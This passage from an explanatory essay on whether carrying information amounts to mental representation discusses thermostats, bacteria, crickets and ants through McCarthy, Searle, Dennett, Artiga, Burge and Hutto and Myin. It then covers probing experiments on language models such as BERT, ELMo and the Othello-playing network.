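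A rock's warmth fails Shea's conditions, since nothing has stabilised any result the rock produces. A gun's firing pin probably fails too, because a gun doesn't reach its result in different ways from different starting points. Bacteria seem to pass, because their magnets correlate with the direction of oxygen-poor water and selection has stabilised their swimming towards it from wherever they are. Plants' clocks have a good claim to pass as well. A thermostat is harder to exclude than a gun, since it brings a room to the right temperature from many starting points and an engineer designed it to do so. One could add that talk of content is useful only when the inside of the system is fairly complicated, but that would make representation a matter of degree.

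Ganson is more liberal still in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*. He counts Ramsey and Shea among philosophers who think a representation must not be tied to one specific stimulus. On their view, the cells that make your pupils shrink in bright light are mere relays, because they always respond to the same stimulus in the same way. Ganson thinks even such a reflex may depend on representation, and he proposes a way to test whether it does.

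His main case is a predator that avoids brightly coloured frogs. Some of these frogs are so poisonous that a predator can't learn from its mistakes, so the avoidance has to come from natural selection. Dretske's argument about the moth applies here too, since the predator would go on avoiding frogs with these colours even if they were all harmless.

Ganson accepts this, but points out that we may want to explain why the behaviour *succeeds* as well as why it happens. Suppose 90% of bright frogs are poisonous, so the predator is right to avoid a bright frog nine times in ten. Now suppose we release harmless bright frogs until only 30% are poisonous. The predator's eyes, nerves and muscles are unchanged, and its visual states still cause it to turn away, but seven in ten of the bright frogs it avoids are now safe to eat. We have changed the information without changing the causal role of the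 visual states, and the behaviour succeeds less often, so the information must have helped to explain its success.

The same test works for animals in which a chemical from a male triggers ovulation. The chemical is useful to the female only because it correlates with the presence of a mate. If we spread the chemical where there were no males, she would still ovulate but gain nothing.

This condition neatly separates information from mere causation, and it answers the claim that information is idle in all reflexes. It excludes rocks, because nothing a rock does counts as success. But it may not exclude much else. The locksmith made your front door lock open for a certain shape of key because the people who have that key usually live there. If someone sold copies to burglars, the lock would still open for the same shape of key, but it would be much worse at letting in only the right people.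 So the information the key's shape carried about who was at the door helps explain the lock's success.

Ganson could accept that the lock represents who is at the door, since he follows Dretske in treating the thermostat as a case of recruitment. Ramsey would presumably say that the locksmith exploited a correlation, as the gardener did with her tree, and that this doesn't make any part of the lock a representation. The test shows that the correlation matters to how well the lock works. It doesn't settle their disagreement, which is about whether a state that is useful because of a correlation is thereby *used* as a representation.

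## Accepting widespread representation, or denying that information gives content

Philosophers who try to say what information needs in order to count as representation keep finding that a plant's internal clock or a front door lock has it too. One response is to accept that such things represent, and not treat this as an objection to informational theories. Another is to conclude that these theories start from a mistake, because information never becomes content, whatever we add to it.

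### The thermostat's three beliefs

The computer scientist John McCarthy thought it was legitimate to ascribe beliefs even to thermostats. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) distinguished between when it is legitimate to say that a machine believes something and when it is useful. It is legitimate if the statement expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps us understand the machine, predict what it will do, or repair it. He admitted that we can understand thermostats perfectly well without mentioning beliefs, but he defended the ascription partly to provoke people who considered such talk sloppy.

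McCarthy's thermostat turns the heating off when the room is a degree too warm and on when it is a degree too cold. He gave it one goal, that the room should be OK, and only three possible beliefs: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, and that it is OK. He gave it no belief even about whether the heating is on. When the philosopher John Searle asked him what his thermostat believed, McCarthy listed the same three beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints the exchange from one of Searle's books.

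We could pair a machine's states with sentences in any way we liked, so McCarthy proposed criteria for judging a whole set of pairings. The beliefs we ascribe should be reasonably consistent and include some of their obvious consequences. They should change for sensible reasons, such as new observations. If we also ascribe goals, the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve them. We should ascribe no more beliefs than we need to account for what the machine does. This last criterion rules out ascribing beliefs to a stone, because we can account for what it does without them.

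Ascribing beliefs to a system becomes more useful as the system becomes more complicated. McCarthy's example was a computer that many people share. If it won't run someone's program, an engineer might wonder whether the system believes that the program has just run, or that the user has exhausted their quota. She can often check either possibility without knowing much about how the system works inside. A complete listing of the code might help her less, because she usually can't observe the system's state, and simulating it could take far too long.

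It is less clear that the thermostat passes McCarthy's test for legitimacy. If you hear that your aunt thinks the sitting room is too cold, you can expect her to turn up the heating, put on a cardigan, say yes if you ask whether she is cold, and perhaps worry about the pipes. If you hear that the thermostat thinks so, you can expect only the heating to come on. McCarthy wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and he refused to discuss objections of the form "unless it also does X". That is a reasonable way to study simple machines, but what we learn about the thermostat seems to be a small part of what we learn about the aunt, rather than the same information.

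Another worry is that different sets of beliefs might fit a machine equally well. In a letter to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, McCarthy (1986) compared finding a machine's beliefs to breaking a cipher. Shannon had shown that a coded message is extremely unlikely to have two quite different solutions if the key is much shorter than the message. McCarthy thought that a fairly elaborate robot would likewise have only one good interpretation. He added that things produced by neither design nor natural selection almost never have an interesting interpretation.

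This gives us a further reason to leave out rocks, but it does little to settle what the thermostat believes. Very short ciphers can have several solutions, and a device with three states is like a very short cipher. McCarthy himself described another set of beliefs for the thermostat, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He wasn't sure which set was better.

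### Searle's hunk of metal

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, ridiculed the idea that thermostats have beliefs. He asked the reader to look at the "hunk of metal on the wall" and consider what it would take for it to have real beliefs, which might be nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He said he was simply asserting that thermostats don't have beliefs and that a theory that implies they do must be false, but there are some arguments behind the ridicule.

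Searle thought that a science of the mind should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. A theory on which thermostats have beliefs in the same sense that we do can't explain the difference, because it implies that minds are everywhere. He also thought that the difference must lie in the systems themselves. If it lay in how we choose to describe them, someone could decide to treat hurricanes as having minds and people as lacking them. He thought we say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because we see our tools as extensions of our own purposes, and so describe them in terms that literally apply only to us.

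The rest of Searle's paper argues that computer programs understand no more than the door does. It imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following rules, written in English, for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers to questions are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

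McCarthy answered in his *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant that telephones and light switches have beliefs. He held that we should ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about it. Thermostats sometimes qualify, as when we tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot. He compared including thermostats to including 0 and 1 among the numbers. Nobody would need numbers if every collection had one thing in it or none, but a theory of numbers has to cover the simple cases as well as the interesting ones.

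This answers the charge that the mind is everywhere, but probably not the demand for a difference in the systems themselves. The best way to express what someone knows about a system depends on who they are. A child may find it helpful to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat and a heating engineer may have no use for them, but it would be odd if the same thermostat had beliefs for one and not the other. The comparison with 0 and 1 also assumes that thermostats and people are on a single scale, which Searle denied.

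### The intentional stance

Dennett had a more developed view of the same kind. In his 1981 paper *True Believers*, he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume the thing will work as its maker intended, which is how we know an alarm clock will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as rational. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone playing against a chess computer does best to take the intentional stance and ask which move would be good for the computer.

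Dennett holds that to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively from the intentional stance. Unlike informational theories, his view ascribes beliefs based on how well these predictions work rather than on finding an inner state that carries the right information. He still expected that anything so predictable would need complex internal workings to keep track of its surroundings.

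Dennett knew that one could take the intentional stance towards anything. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. From this we can correctly predict that the lectern won't move, but we knew that already. So the stance has to give us predictions that we could not easily have made without it.

A thermostat barely passes this test. Dennett imagined giving one an eye to spot people shivering, an ear to hear their complaints, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. The more we add, the fewer interpretations fit. You could use a plain thermostat, but not the improved one, to control the heater in a fish tank, and we would then say that its beliefs were about water, though nothing inside it had changed.

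Ned Block raised an influential objection to this kind of view. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by looking up what comes next. We could predict its remarks from the intentional stance as well as we predict a person's, but it seems to have no intelligence of its own. One can reply that such a machine would be impossibly large, so in practice anything that talks sensibly must work in some other way. That may be true, but this reply suggests that we care about what happens inside whatever is talking, and use successful prediction only as evidence of it.

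Dennett also rejected Searle's contrast between our own intentionality and the kind that tools borrow from us. His 1987 paper *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* describes a drinks machine that enters a certain state when someone inserts an American quarter. A Panamanian coin of the same size has the same effect, so in New York the machine makes a mistake when it accepts one. If someone takes the machine to Panama to sell drinks for Panamanian coins, accepting them is no longer a mistake, although the machine works exactly as before. Dennett thought that our own states get their meaning in much the same way, with natural selection in place of the machine's owner, and that there is no deeper fact about what they really mean. McCarthy wrote to him that he had understood their disagreement with Searle.

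Someone who agrees with Dennett can say that there may be no fact about whether a bacterium's magnets represent oxygen or magnetism. But they have to say the same about what some of their own thoughts represent, which many people find harder to accept.

### Crickets and bats

In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Marc Artiga makes the more literal claim that many states of insects, plants and bacteria are representations in the full sense, whether or not it is convenient to call them that. He means detectors, which are states that respond to a specific kind of stimulus by triggering a specific effect.

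Artiga's main example is a cricket avoiding a bat. Bats use ultrasound to find crickets. Some receptors in the cricket's ears respond to the ultrasound and activate a nerve cell called AN2, and the cricket steers away. Artiga argues that AN2's activity represents a bat because it has three features we expect of representations: its content helps explain behaviour, ascribing that content guides research, and it can misrepresent.

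Dretske would have accepted that AN2 represents bats but denied that this explains what a particular cricket does. He gave the same reason about moths, which would go on diving even if the sound no longer came from bats. Artiga replies that learned behaviour also persists if the change is recent enough. A rat that has learned to press a bar for food will go on pressing for a while after the food stops. If the moth's persistence shows that content plays no part, the rat's persistence should show the same. Dretske could answer that the rat will eventually stop, while the moth never will. That is a real difference, but it seems to be about how quickly a mistake gets corrected and whether this happens in one animal or over generations.

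More surprisingly, Artiga thinks that Ramsey, who denied that detectors are representations, should count the cricket's detector as one. Ramsey allowed that some states count as representations because of the task a system performs. No machine can operate on numbers themselves, so an adding machine has to work on symbols that stand for numbers. We can't make sense of the claim that it adds unless we treat its states as standing for numbers. Artiga argues that we likewise can't make sense of how the cricket avoids bats unless AN2's activity stands for bats.

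Adding and avoiding a bat don't seem to be alike. A machine counts as adding only if its output stands for a number. Steering away from a bat is a movement, and it would count as avoiding the bat whatever was happening inside the cricket. This difference looks like a good reason to apply Ramsey's idea only where the output is itself a representation, though Artiga considers that restriction and calls it unmotivated.

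Artiga's more practical evidence comes from research on AN2, which fires both in rapid bursts and in isolated spikes. Biologists investigating which of these carried the signal found that the bursts, unlike the isolated spikes, corresponded to increases in the loudness of the sound and predicted the cricket's steering. He also argues that contents let us group mechanisms that would otherwise look unrelated. Different ant species recognise dead nestmates by different chemicals, and some scatter the bodies while others bury or eat them. If we say that all these ants represent a dead nestmate, we can see what the mechanisms have in common.

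A sceptic could have asked the same questions without mentioning representation, for example by asking which pattern of firing depends on the sound and causes the steering. She could also group the ants by what their mechanisms evolved to do. So the examples show that talk of representation helps biologists find good questions, but not that they need it.

The ants also illustrate error. Living Argentine ants carry the chemicals that mark a corpse, but they also give off others that mask their effect. When researchers put extracts from dead ants on live pupae, workers carried 90% of the pupae to the refuse pile. On Artiga's view, the workers misrepresented the pupae as dead. He rejects some philosophers' further requirements that an organism be able to notice its own mistakes or use its representations when their objects are absent. Noticing a mistake seems to involve representing one's own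 representations, and it is hard to see why an ant would have to do that before it could represent anything else.

### Whether "represents" adds anything

In his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity*, the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that such ascriptions of representation explain nothing. We can describe what a bacterium's magnets respond to, what their biological function is, and where the bacterium normally lives. Once we have done this, calling the magnets "inaccurate" when someone misdirects the bacterium with a bar magnet adds nothing to the explanation.

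Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, sets out the argument like this:

1. Something is a representation only if supposing that it is one helps to explain something.
2. We can explain everything that detectors do in terms of causes, correlations and functions.
3. If we can explain everything a thing does in those terms, supposing that it is a representation explains nothing.

Therefore, detectors are not representations.

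Artiga rejects the third premise. Explanations exclude each other only if they cite different things. Explaining why a pond froze by citing H₂O doesn't imply that the pond contained no water. Teleosemantic theories hold that being a representation just is having certain functions and relations, so an explanation in terms of functions is already an explanation in terms of representation. Anyone who assumes that the two compete is assuming that these theories are false. He also thinks the first premise is too demanding, since a property can be worth having in our theories without being the best thing to mention in every case.

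Schulte (2019), in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism*, replies that this was never the real explanatory challenge, and that Artiga's defence doesn't meet the real one, which arises even without a competing explanation. Suppose someone proposes that for a stone to want to reach the ground just is for it to be heavy. Its weight and its wants would then not be competing explanations, because they would be the same thing, but we would still have no reason to call heaviness wanting. Similarly, if being a representation is the same thing as having certain functions, then citing the functions doesn't make representation redundant, but we still need a reason to accept the identity. Chemists had excellent reasons to identify water with H₂O, whereas the liberal's reason for attributing representations to bacteria is mostly that a theory which works well for other cases happens to cover them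 too.

One of Artiga's examples might supply a reason. Pheromone traps lure male moths with the scent of a female. There is no female in the trap to cause the moth's flight, so a list of the causes acting on it that night leaves out what it was looking for. A sceptic can add that the moth's response evolved because it led moths to females. Artiga would say that this gives the content under another name, while the sceptic would say that it gives everything the explanation needs. It's hard to see what observation would settle the disagreement.

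### Burge's requirement of constancy

Burge thought that representation begins with perception, and that constancy distinguishes perception from other responses to stimulation. A sheet of paper looks white in both sunshine and shade, although it reflects much more light into your eye in the sun. A tilted plate looks round, although its image on your retina is an ellipse. In each case the visual system responds to a property of the object despite large changes in the stimulation it receives. To explain how, scientists have to say which property it is estimating from the light, and Burge thought that talk of accuracy first becomes useful here. A bacterium lacks this constancy. It responds to the forces acting on its magnets, and nothing in it distinguishes those forces from their source.

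This puts the line somewhere among the animals rather than between people and everything else. Burge credited bees and jumping spiders with perception, because they have constancies too.

Artiga discusses a related proposal from Kim Sterelny. Piping plovers pretend to be injured to lead predators away from their young. They react to many different signs of danger, so if one sign had been missing, another would probably have produced the same display. The best explanation of the display therefore mentions the danger rather than any particular sign. Argentine ants respond to a narrow range of chemicals, so a good explanation of their behavior mentions only the chemicals. Sterelny concludes that plovers represent and ants don't.

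Artiga replies that if corpses had smelled different, the ants would have evolved to respond to that smell, so there is a good explanation that mentions corpses too. He admits that this requires imagining a different evolutionary past, but argues that if we hold the past fixed, we lose some human representations as well. For example, there is evidence that five-month-old babies respond specially to spider-like shapes. If this response is innate, only those shapes would set it off, whether or not a spider was there.

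That looks like a good objection to Sterelny but not to Burge. A baby can presumably recognise the shape from nearby or further away, and in bright or dim light, so her visual system has constancies even if her interest in spiders is rigid. An ant that responds to a chemical on contact may have nothing comparable. Burge's harder problem is to explain why constancy should be necessary for any representation at all, rather than for a particularly impressive kind. A phone camera that corrects for the yellow light of a lamp also separates the colour of an object from the colour of the lighting. Burge would probably say that perceiving is something a whole individual does, and that a camera isn't one, but then he needs more than constancy to explain what counts as representing.

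### Why bacteria don't let in rocks

A liberal about representation can accept that bacteria represent things and still deny that rocks do. Artiga points out that tree rings and smoke don't represent anything on the theories he defends, because those theories require one mechanism with the function of producing a state and another with the function of responding to it. Rocks don't represent anything on these theories either, since they have neither mechanism.

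The difficult cases, like adrenaline, are inside our bodies. Critics of liberalism add vasopressin, a hormone that the brain releases when our blood becomes too concentrated and that makes the kidneys return more water to the blood. They find it absurd to say that vasopressin represents concentrated blood, or that saliva represents food.

Artiga suggests two ways to narrow the theory. The first is to require that a signal be arbitrary, meaning that some other signal could have done the same job. Many different patterns of firing could have triggered the cricket's turn, whereas saliva is useful because of its chemistry. The second is to distinguish a signal from a supply. Giving someone a sandwich benefits her directly, while telling her where the sandwiches are benefits her only because there are sandwiches there. Oxygen in the blood benefits the muscles directly, as the sandwich does, which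 explains why it isn't a message to them.

Neither suggestion excludes vasopressin, and Artiga accepts that it represents. Physiologists already describe hormones as signals between organs, so perhaps only philosophers find this strange. Even if he counts too many things as representers, his view is far from saying that everything represents.

### Hutto and Myin's dilemma

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think the liberals have misunderstood what a representation is, rather than found too many of them. In their 2013 book *Radicalizing Enactivism*, they present informational theorists with a dilemma about what "information" means.

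"Information" might mean only that one thing covaries with another, as the number of a tree's rings does with its age. This sense of the word raises no scientific difficulty. But covariation can't be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate, as content can.

Perhaps information already has content, and the senses pick it up from the world. That would explain where minds get content, but it would also mean that there was content in the world before there were any minds, and no science has found it there. Hutto and Myin call the task of explaining how covariation could give rise to content the Hard Problem of Content.

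The obvious reply is that hardly anyone now thinks covariation is enough for content. Dretske and Millikan added functions to make room for error. Hutto and Myin answer that functions allow for failure, which is different from falsehood. A tin opener that slips off the rim has failed to do its job, but it hasn't misrepresented the tin. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has also failed, because it gets nothing to eat. For its response to have a false content, the frog would have to take the pellet *as* a fly, or *as* food, rather than as a small dark thing. Hutto and Myin argue that selection can't account for that distinction, because where flies were the only small dark things around, the frogs that snapped at small dark things were the same frogs that snapped at flies.

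They don't conclude that frogs are mindless. Frogs direct their behaviour at flies, and the history of frogs and flies explains why. In their view, a creature has contents only once it has learned to take part in social practices with shared standards of truth, above all language use.

Rupert replies to a similar worry about indication that a theorist may define a relation and then see whether it explains anything. We can extend this reply to the present argument. Chemists proposed that H₂O *amounts to* water and found that this explained how water behaves, without first having to prove it. If a theorist says that content is a certain kind of tracking by a certain kind of system, we should ask whether this helps us to understand why someone said hello to the wrong man. Hutto and Myin can fairly insist that whatever she defines must have accuracy conditions, or she is no longer talking about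 content. But she can include these conditions in the definition and see whether they help to explain anything.

Their own account may also have the problem they find in others. If nothing a frog does can give it content, we need to know how a group of creatures without content acquires it by correcting each other. Hunger corrects a frog that snaps at pellets (or at least a lineage of frogs), but this supposedly isn't enough to give it content. It isn't obvious why correction by other members of the group should be different in kind, unless they already understand what they are correcting.

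### Is the dispute only verbal?

One way to test whether this dispute is only about words is to stop using "content" and "represents" and see what the two sides still disagree about. Both agree that something in a frog's brain responds to small dark moving things, that it evolved because it led frogs to flies, that a pellet also sets it off, and that the frog goes hungry as a result. The liberal calls this misrepresentation, while Hutto and Myin call it a misdirected response. It is hard to find any disagreement between them beyond that choice of words.

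Artiga denies that the dispute is merely about a word. Everyone involved agrees that representations have accuracy conditions, that these conditions help determine what kind of state something is, and that citing them must explain something. They are therefore arguing about the same idea. But they could still disagree only about how much citing these conditions must explain, and in the frog's case that seems to be the main difference.

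A real disagreement is easier to see in the case of more sophisticated animals that have no language. In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish reported recordings from rats pausing at a choice point in a maze. Cells that normally fire when a rat is in a particular place fired in sequence, as if the rat were running first down one path and then down the other. The natural explanation is that these cells represented places where the rat wasn't. Someone who thinks only language users have contents needs a different explanation, and can't just say that the cells were responding to those places, because the rat was somewhere else at the time.

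### Content and consciousness

Other philosophers agree that information doesn't give content, but think that consciousness does. In 1980, Searle said only that the brain's causal powers produce intentionality and that a program by itself can't. In his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he added that a state has content only if it could become conscious. His reason was that we always think about a thing in some particular way. A person can want water without wanting H₂O, even though water is H₂O. Searle thought that no facts about her behaviour or neurons could determine which she wanted, and that the difference depends only on how things seem, or could seem, to her.

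In *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), Angela Mendelovici argues against what she calls tracking theories, which say that to represent something is to detect it, carry information about it, or have the function of doing so. Her main complaint is that these theories give the wrong contents, whether or not they give contents to too many things. When you look at a ripe tomato, your visual system tracks how its surface reflects light of different wavelengths, but you seem to see a simple, uniform redness that looks nothing like a fact about wavelengths. If nothing outside your head has that quality, then nothing could track it, and your visual state must get that content some other way. Mendelovici concludes that the basic kind of content is the same thing as conscious experience.

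A tracking theorist can reply that your visual state represents the reflectance without revealing its nature, just as people talked about H₂O for centuries before they knew any chemistry. Whether this works depends on whether the way red looks is part of *what* you represent or, as tracking theorists say, only part of *how* you represent it. Mendelovici thinks the look is what a theory of content should explain.

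On this view, rocks and thermostats clearly don't represent anything unless they are conscious. Some philosophers think everything is conscious to some degree, so for them rocks might represent after all. But a naturalist who accepts this view has to give up on explaining content through ordinary physical relations such as carrying information. If content depends on consciousness, we can't explain content until we can explain consciousness, and nobody has a generally accepted way to do that. A defender can reply that if the two are the same thing, content was never an easier problem that we could solve first. That may be right, but it leaves the naturalist without a theory of content for now.

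### Where each view draws the line

None of these views has to say that a rock represents. They disagree about nearly everything between the rock and an adult human being:

| What representing requires | Thermostat | Bacterium | Bee |
|---|---|---|---|
| That ascribing beliefs be useful | Just about | Perhaps | Probably |
| A detector that has a function | Only if functions from design count | Yes | Yes |
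| Perceptual constancy | No | No | Yes |
| Shared standards of truth | No | No | No |
| Consciousness | No | Presumably not | Only if bees are conscious |

For the liberal, saying that something represents tells us that one of its states has a certain function and can go wrong. This is informative about a cricket or an unfamiliar organ, but it no longer tells us what is special about minds. For that, psychologists have to talk about particular kinds of representation, such as those that an animal can combine, store, or use when the thing they are about is absent. This drawback seems fairly small, since psychologists need to distinguish those kinds anyway.

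People who tie content to language or consciousness can still use the word "content" to distinguish minds from other things, but they have to replace many explanations that cite content in other cases. For example, a bump looks like a hollow when its shading is reversed, and vision scientists explain this by saying that the visual system assumes light comes from above. Nobody is conscious of making this assumption, and it doesn't seem to depend on language. Searle was prepared to say that there are only neurons firing in such cases, so he would need to explain the illusion without citing a mistaken assumption about the light.

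## Information found inside AI models, and whether the models use it

A biologist studying what a cricket's nerve cells represent can record from only a few at a time. A researcher studying an artificial neural network can record every internal state, change any of them, run the same input again, and compare the network with an untrained copy. This has let researchers investigate some of the questions about rocks and thermostats experimentally, and prove theorems about a couple of them.

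*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) describes how a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, processes the words "The cat sat on the". The model turns each word into a list of numbers, which at first depends only on the word itself. A series of layers then recomputes the lists. Each layer mixes some information from earlier words into a word's list, multiplies the numbers by weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The model uses the last list to calculate a probability for every possible next word, ideally a high one for "mat" and a low one for "aardvark". Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every text. The lists that the layers produce, called activations, change with the text, so they are the natural place to look for states that represent something.

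A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off these activations. Suppose the property is a word's part of speech, such as whether "love" is a noun, as in "love is blind", or a verb, as in "I love you". Researchers take sentences that linguists have already labelled, run them through the network without changing its weights, and record each word's activations at some layer. They train the probe to predict the labels from the activations, then test it on other sentences. A linear probe scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the label with the highest score. More powerful probes have one or more layers of their own between the activations and the scores. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, describes training a probe as estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property. Even if the probe is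 nearly always right, the network may not represent parts of speech.

### Why the information was bound to be there

Let S be a sentence, T some property of it, and R the activations it produces. Since the weights are fixed, the network computes R from S and nothing else. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, implies that computing something from a signal never increases the information about anything else:

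I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

So the activations can't carry more information about grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the sentence S can in principle be recovered from the activations R, which makes S a function of R. The inequality then holds in the other direction too, so the activations and the sentence carry the same amount of information about grammar.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew this conclusion about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. There are only countably many sentences, while a list of real numbers can take uncountably many values, so two sentences have essentially no chance of landing on exactly the same list. If so, BERT's activations carry exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence. (Real computers round their numbers,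 so in practice the equality is only approximate.)

This derivation does not depend on training. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, almost surely give different inputs different internal states, even when their weights are random. So an untrained transformer already carries all the information that a text carries about its grammar, its mood, or the nationality of its author. The warm rock lost more than half of the information about whether the sun had shone, so the untrained transformer is a stronger version of the same argument.

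Yet training must change something. When a radiologist and a child look at the same X-ray, the light reaching their eyes carries the same information about a tumour, but only the radiologist can extract it. Mutual information doesn't reflect this difference, because it measures what a reader with unlimited time and skill could work out.

### The light on the stairs

Information can be fully present and still be hard to extract. For example, a staircase light may have one switch upstairs and one downstairs, and be on when exactly one of them is up. Logicians call this relation exclusive-or.

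| Upstairs switch | Downstairs switch | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off |
| Down | Up | On |
| Up | Down | On |
| Up | Up | Off |

Suppose the four cases are equally likely. One person writes down the position of the upstairs switch and whether the light is on. Another writes down the positions of both switches. We can work out each record from the other, so converting between them is an invertible recoding, and both carry the full 1 bit of information about the light.

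But a linear classifier can detect whether the light is on only from the first record. If the second record uses 1 for up and 0 for down, the classifier outputs "on" when *a* × upstairs + *b* × downstairs + *c* is above zero. To get all four cases right, *a* + *c* and *b* + *c* must both be above zero, while *c* and *a* + *b* + *c* must both be zero or less. This is impossible, because adding the first pair makes *a* + *b* + 2*c* positive, while adding the second pair makes the same sum zero or less. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four cases right, for example by outputting "on" whenever either switch is up.

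A classifier with two extra units does better. One unit counts how many switches are up, and the other outputs 1 if both are up and 0 otherwise. Subtracting twice the second output from the first gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, the correct answers for all four switch settings.

Information may be present in a model even if a linear probe fails to find it, because it may be encoded nonlinearly. More powerful probes can detect nonlinear encodings, but they may also compute the information themselves from the model's activations.

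### Probing for random labels

The first of the well-known remedies came from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which examined how much of a probe's success was due to the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, a language model from before BERT, and 45 part-of-speech labels. For comparison, they made up a control task in which each word in the vocabulary was given a random label that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can do well at this task only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

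| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 units could learn almost anything about the words, so we learn little about ELMo from its success, even though all three probes look the same on the real labels alone. On the harder task of finding which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically, a probe of this size did slightly better with the random rule (93.0%) than with the real grammar (92.3%). Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify each word.

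Researchers still use such controls, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). Hewitt and Liang said that only the probe could learn the random labels, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that randomness stops a network's activations from encoding them. A word's random label depends only on which word it is, and the activations identify the word. So in Shannon's sense ELMo's activations do carry the information that "dog" drew label 17, even though the label was drawn after ELMo was trained. Nobody would say that ELMo represents the result of that draw, which shows how little it takes to carry information.

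Pimentel and colleagues saw no difference between a probe learning a task and finding the information in the activations, so they argued that researchers should use the most powerful probe they can. A probe's score gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. They also saw no reason to penalise probes for memorising, since learning a language involves a lot of memorising.

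Pimentel and colleagues measured how much more BERT's activations reveal than fastText, a simpler method that gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. BERT revealed more about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, by less than 9% each time. It revealed more about grammatical dependencies in all eleven, by at most about 12%. In a few cases BERT seemed to carry less information than fastText, which the theorem rules out, because the probes had failed to extract it. They concluded that researchers really care about how easily information can be extracted, and that nobody had a satisfactory definition of this.

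### Information for a limited reader

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) offers one definition. It begins with the example of an army that intercepts its enemy's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to everyone else.

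Xu and colleagues therefore specify a reader. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Each rule f takes a signal x and gives a probability to every possible value y of the property. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average number of bits of surprise under the best rule available:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

The usable information is the amount by which seeing the signal reduces this uncertainty:

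I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the reader's uncertainty without the signal. If V contains every possible rule, this is just mutual information.

The stairs show how much usable information depends on the reader. Suppose the reader must give a probability that the light is on, and that the log odds have to be a weighted sum of the two switch positions plus a constant. The best such rule gives even odds every time, so the usable information is zero. (Some rules of this kind favor the right answer in three cases, but they lose more on the fourth than they gain on the others.) If the same reader gets the other record, which includes the light, the usable information is 1 bit. Recoding the signal has therefore created usable information, which can never happen with mutual information. Training seems to do roughly this to a network's layers.

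Other researchers proposed different limits. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* counts, roughly, how many bits it takes to describe the labels to someone who has the activations but still has to learn to read them. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits how many examples the reader has seen. With very few examples, BERT's long lists of numbers provide less information than a much simpler code, because the reader has so much to learn before being able to read them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to comparing networks.

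This brings the measure closer to what philosophers wanted from "use", but we still have to choose the reader, since a lizard can use a rock's warmth even though the rock can't. If we want to know what a network represents, the reader should presumably be the rest of that network, because that is what turns the activations into an answer. Even then, information that later layers *could* use may make no difference to what they do.

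### Changing the board

Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by interfering with that information. The best-known example involves Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves, such as F5, D6, C3, without giving it the rules or any description of the board. It learned to predict legal moves, although there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of only 1.7%. Similar probes did much worse on an untrained copy of the network.

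However, these probes were nonlinear. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the activations might only record the list of moves, and that a powerful probe could learn the rules during its own training and compute the board position from those moves.

Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as white instead of black, and then let the network finish its calculation. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, and the network's predictions mostly changed to match the edited board. Judged against the edited board, the predictions contained between two and three errors on average before the edit and far fewer than one after it. This also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, so the predictions can't just have come from memorized games that were similar. If the information had been present but unused, editing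 it should not have had this effect.

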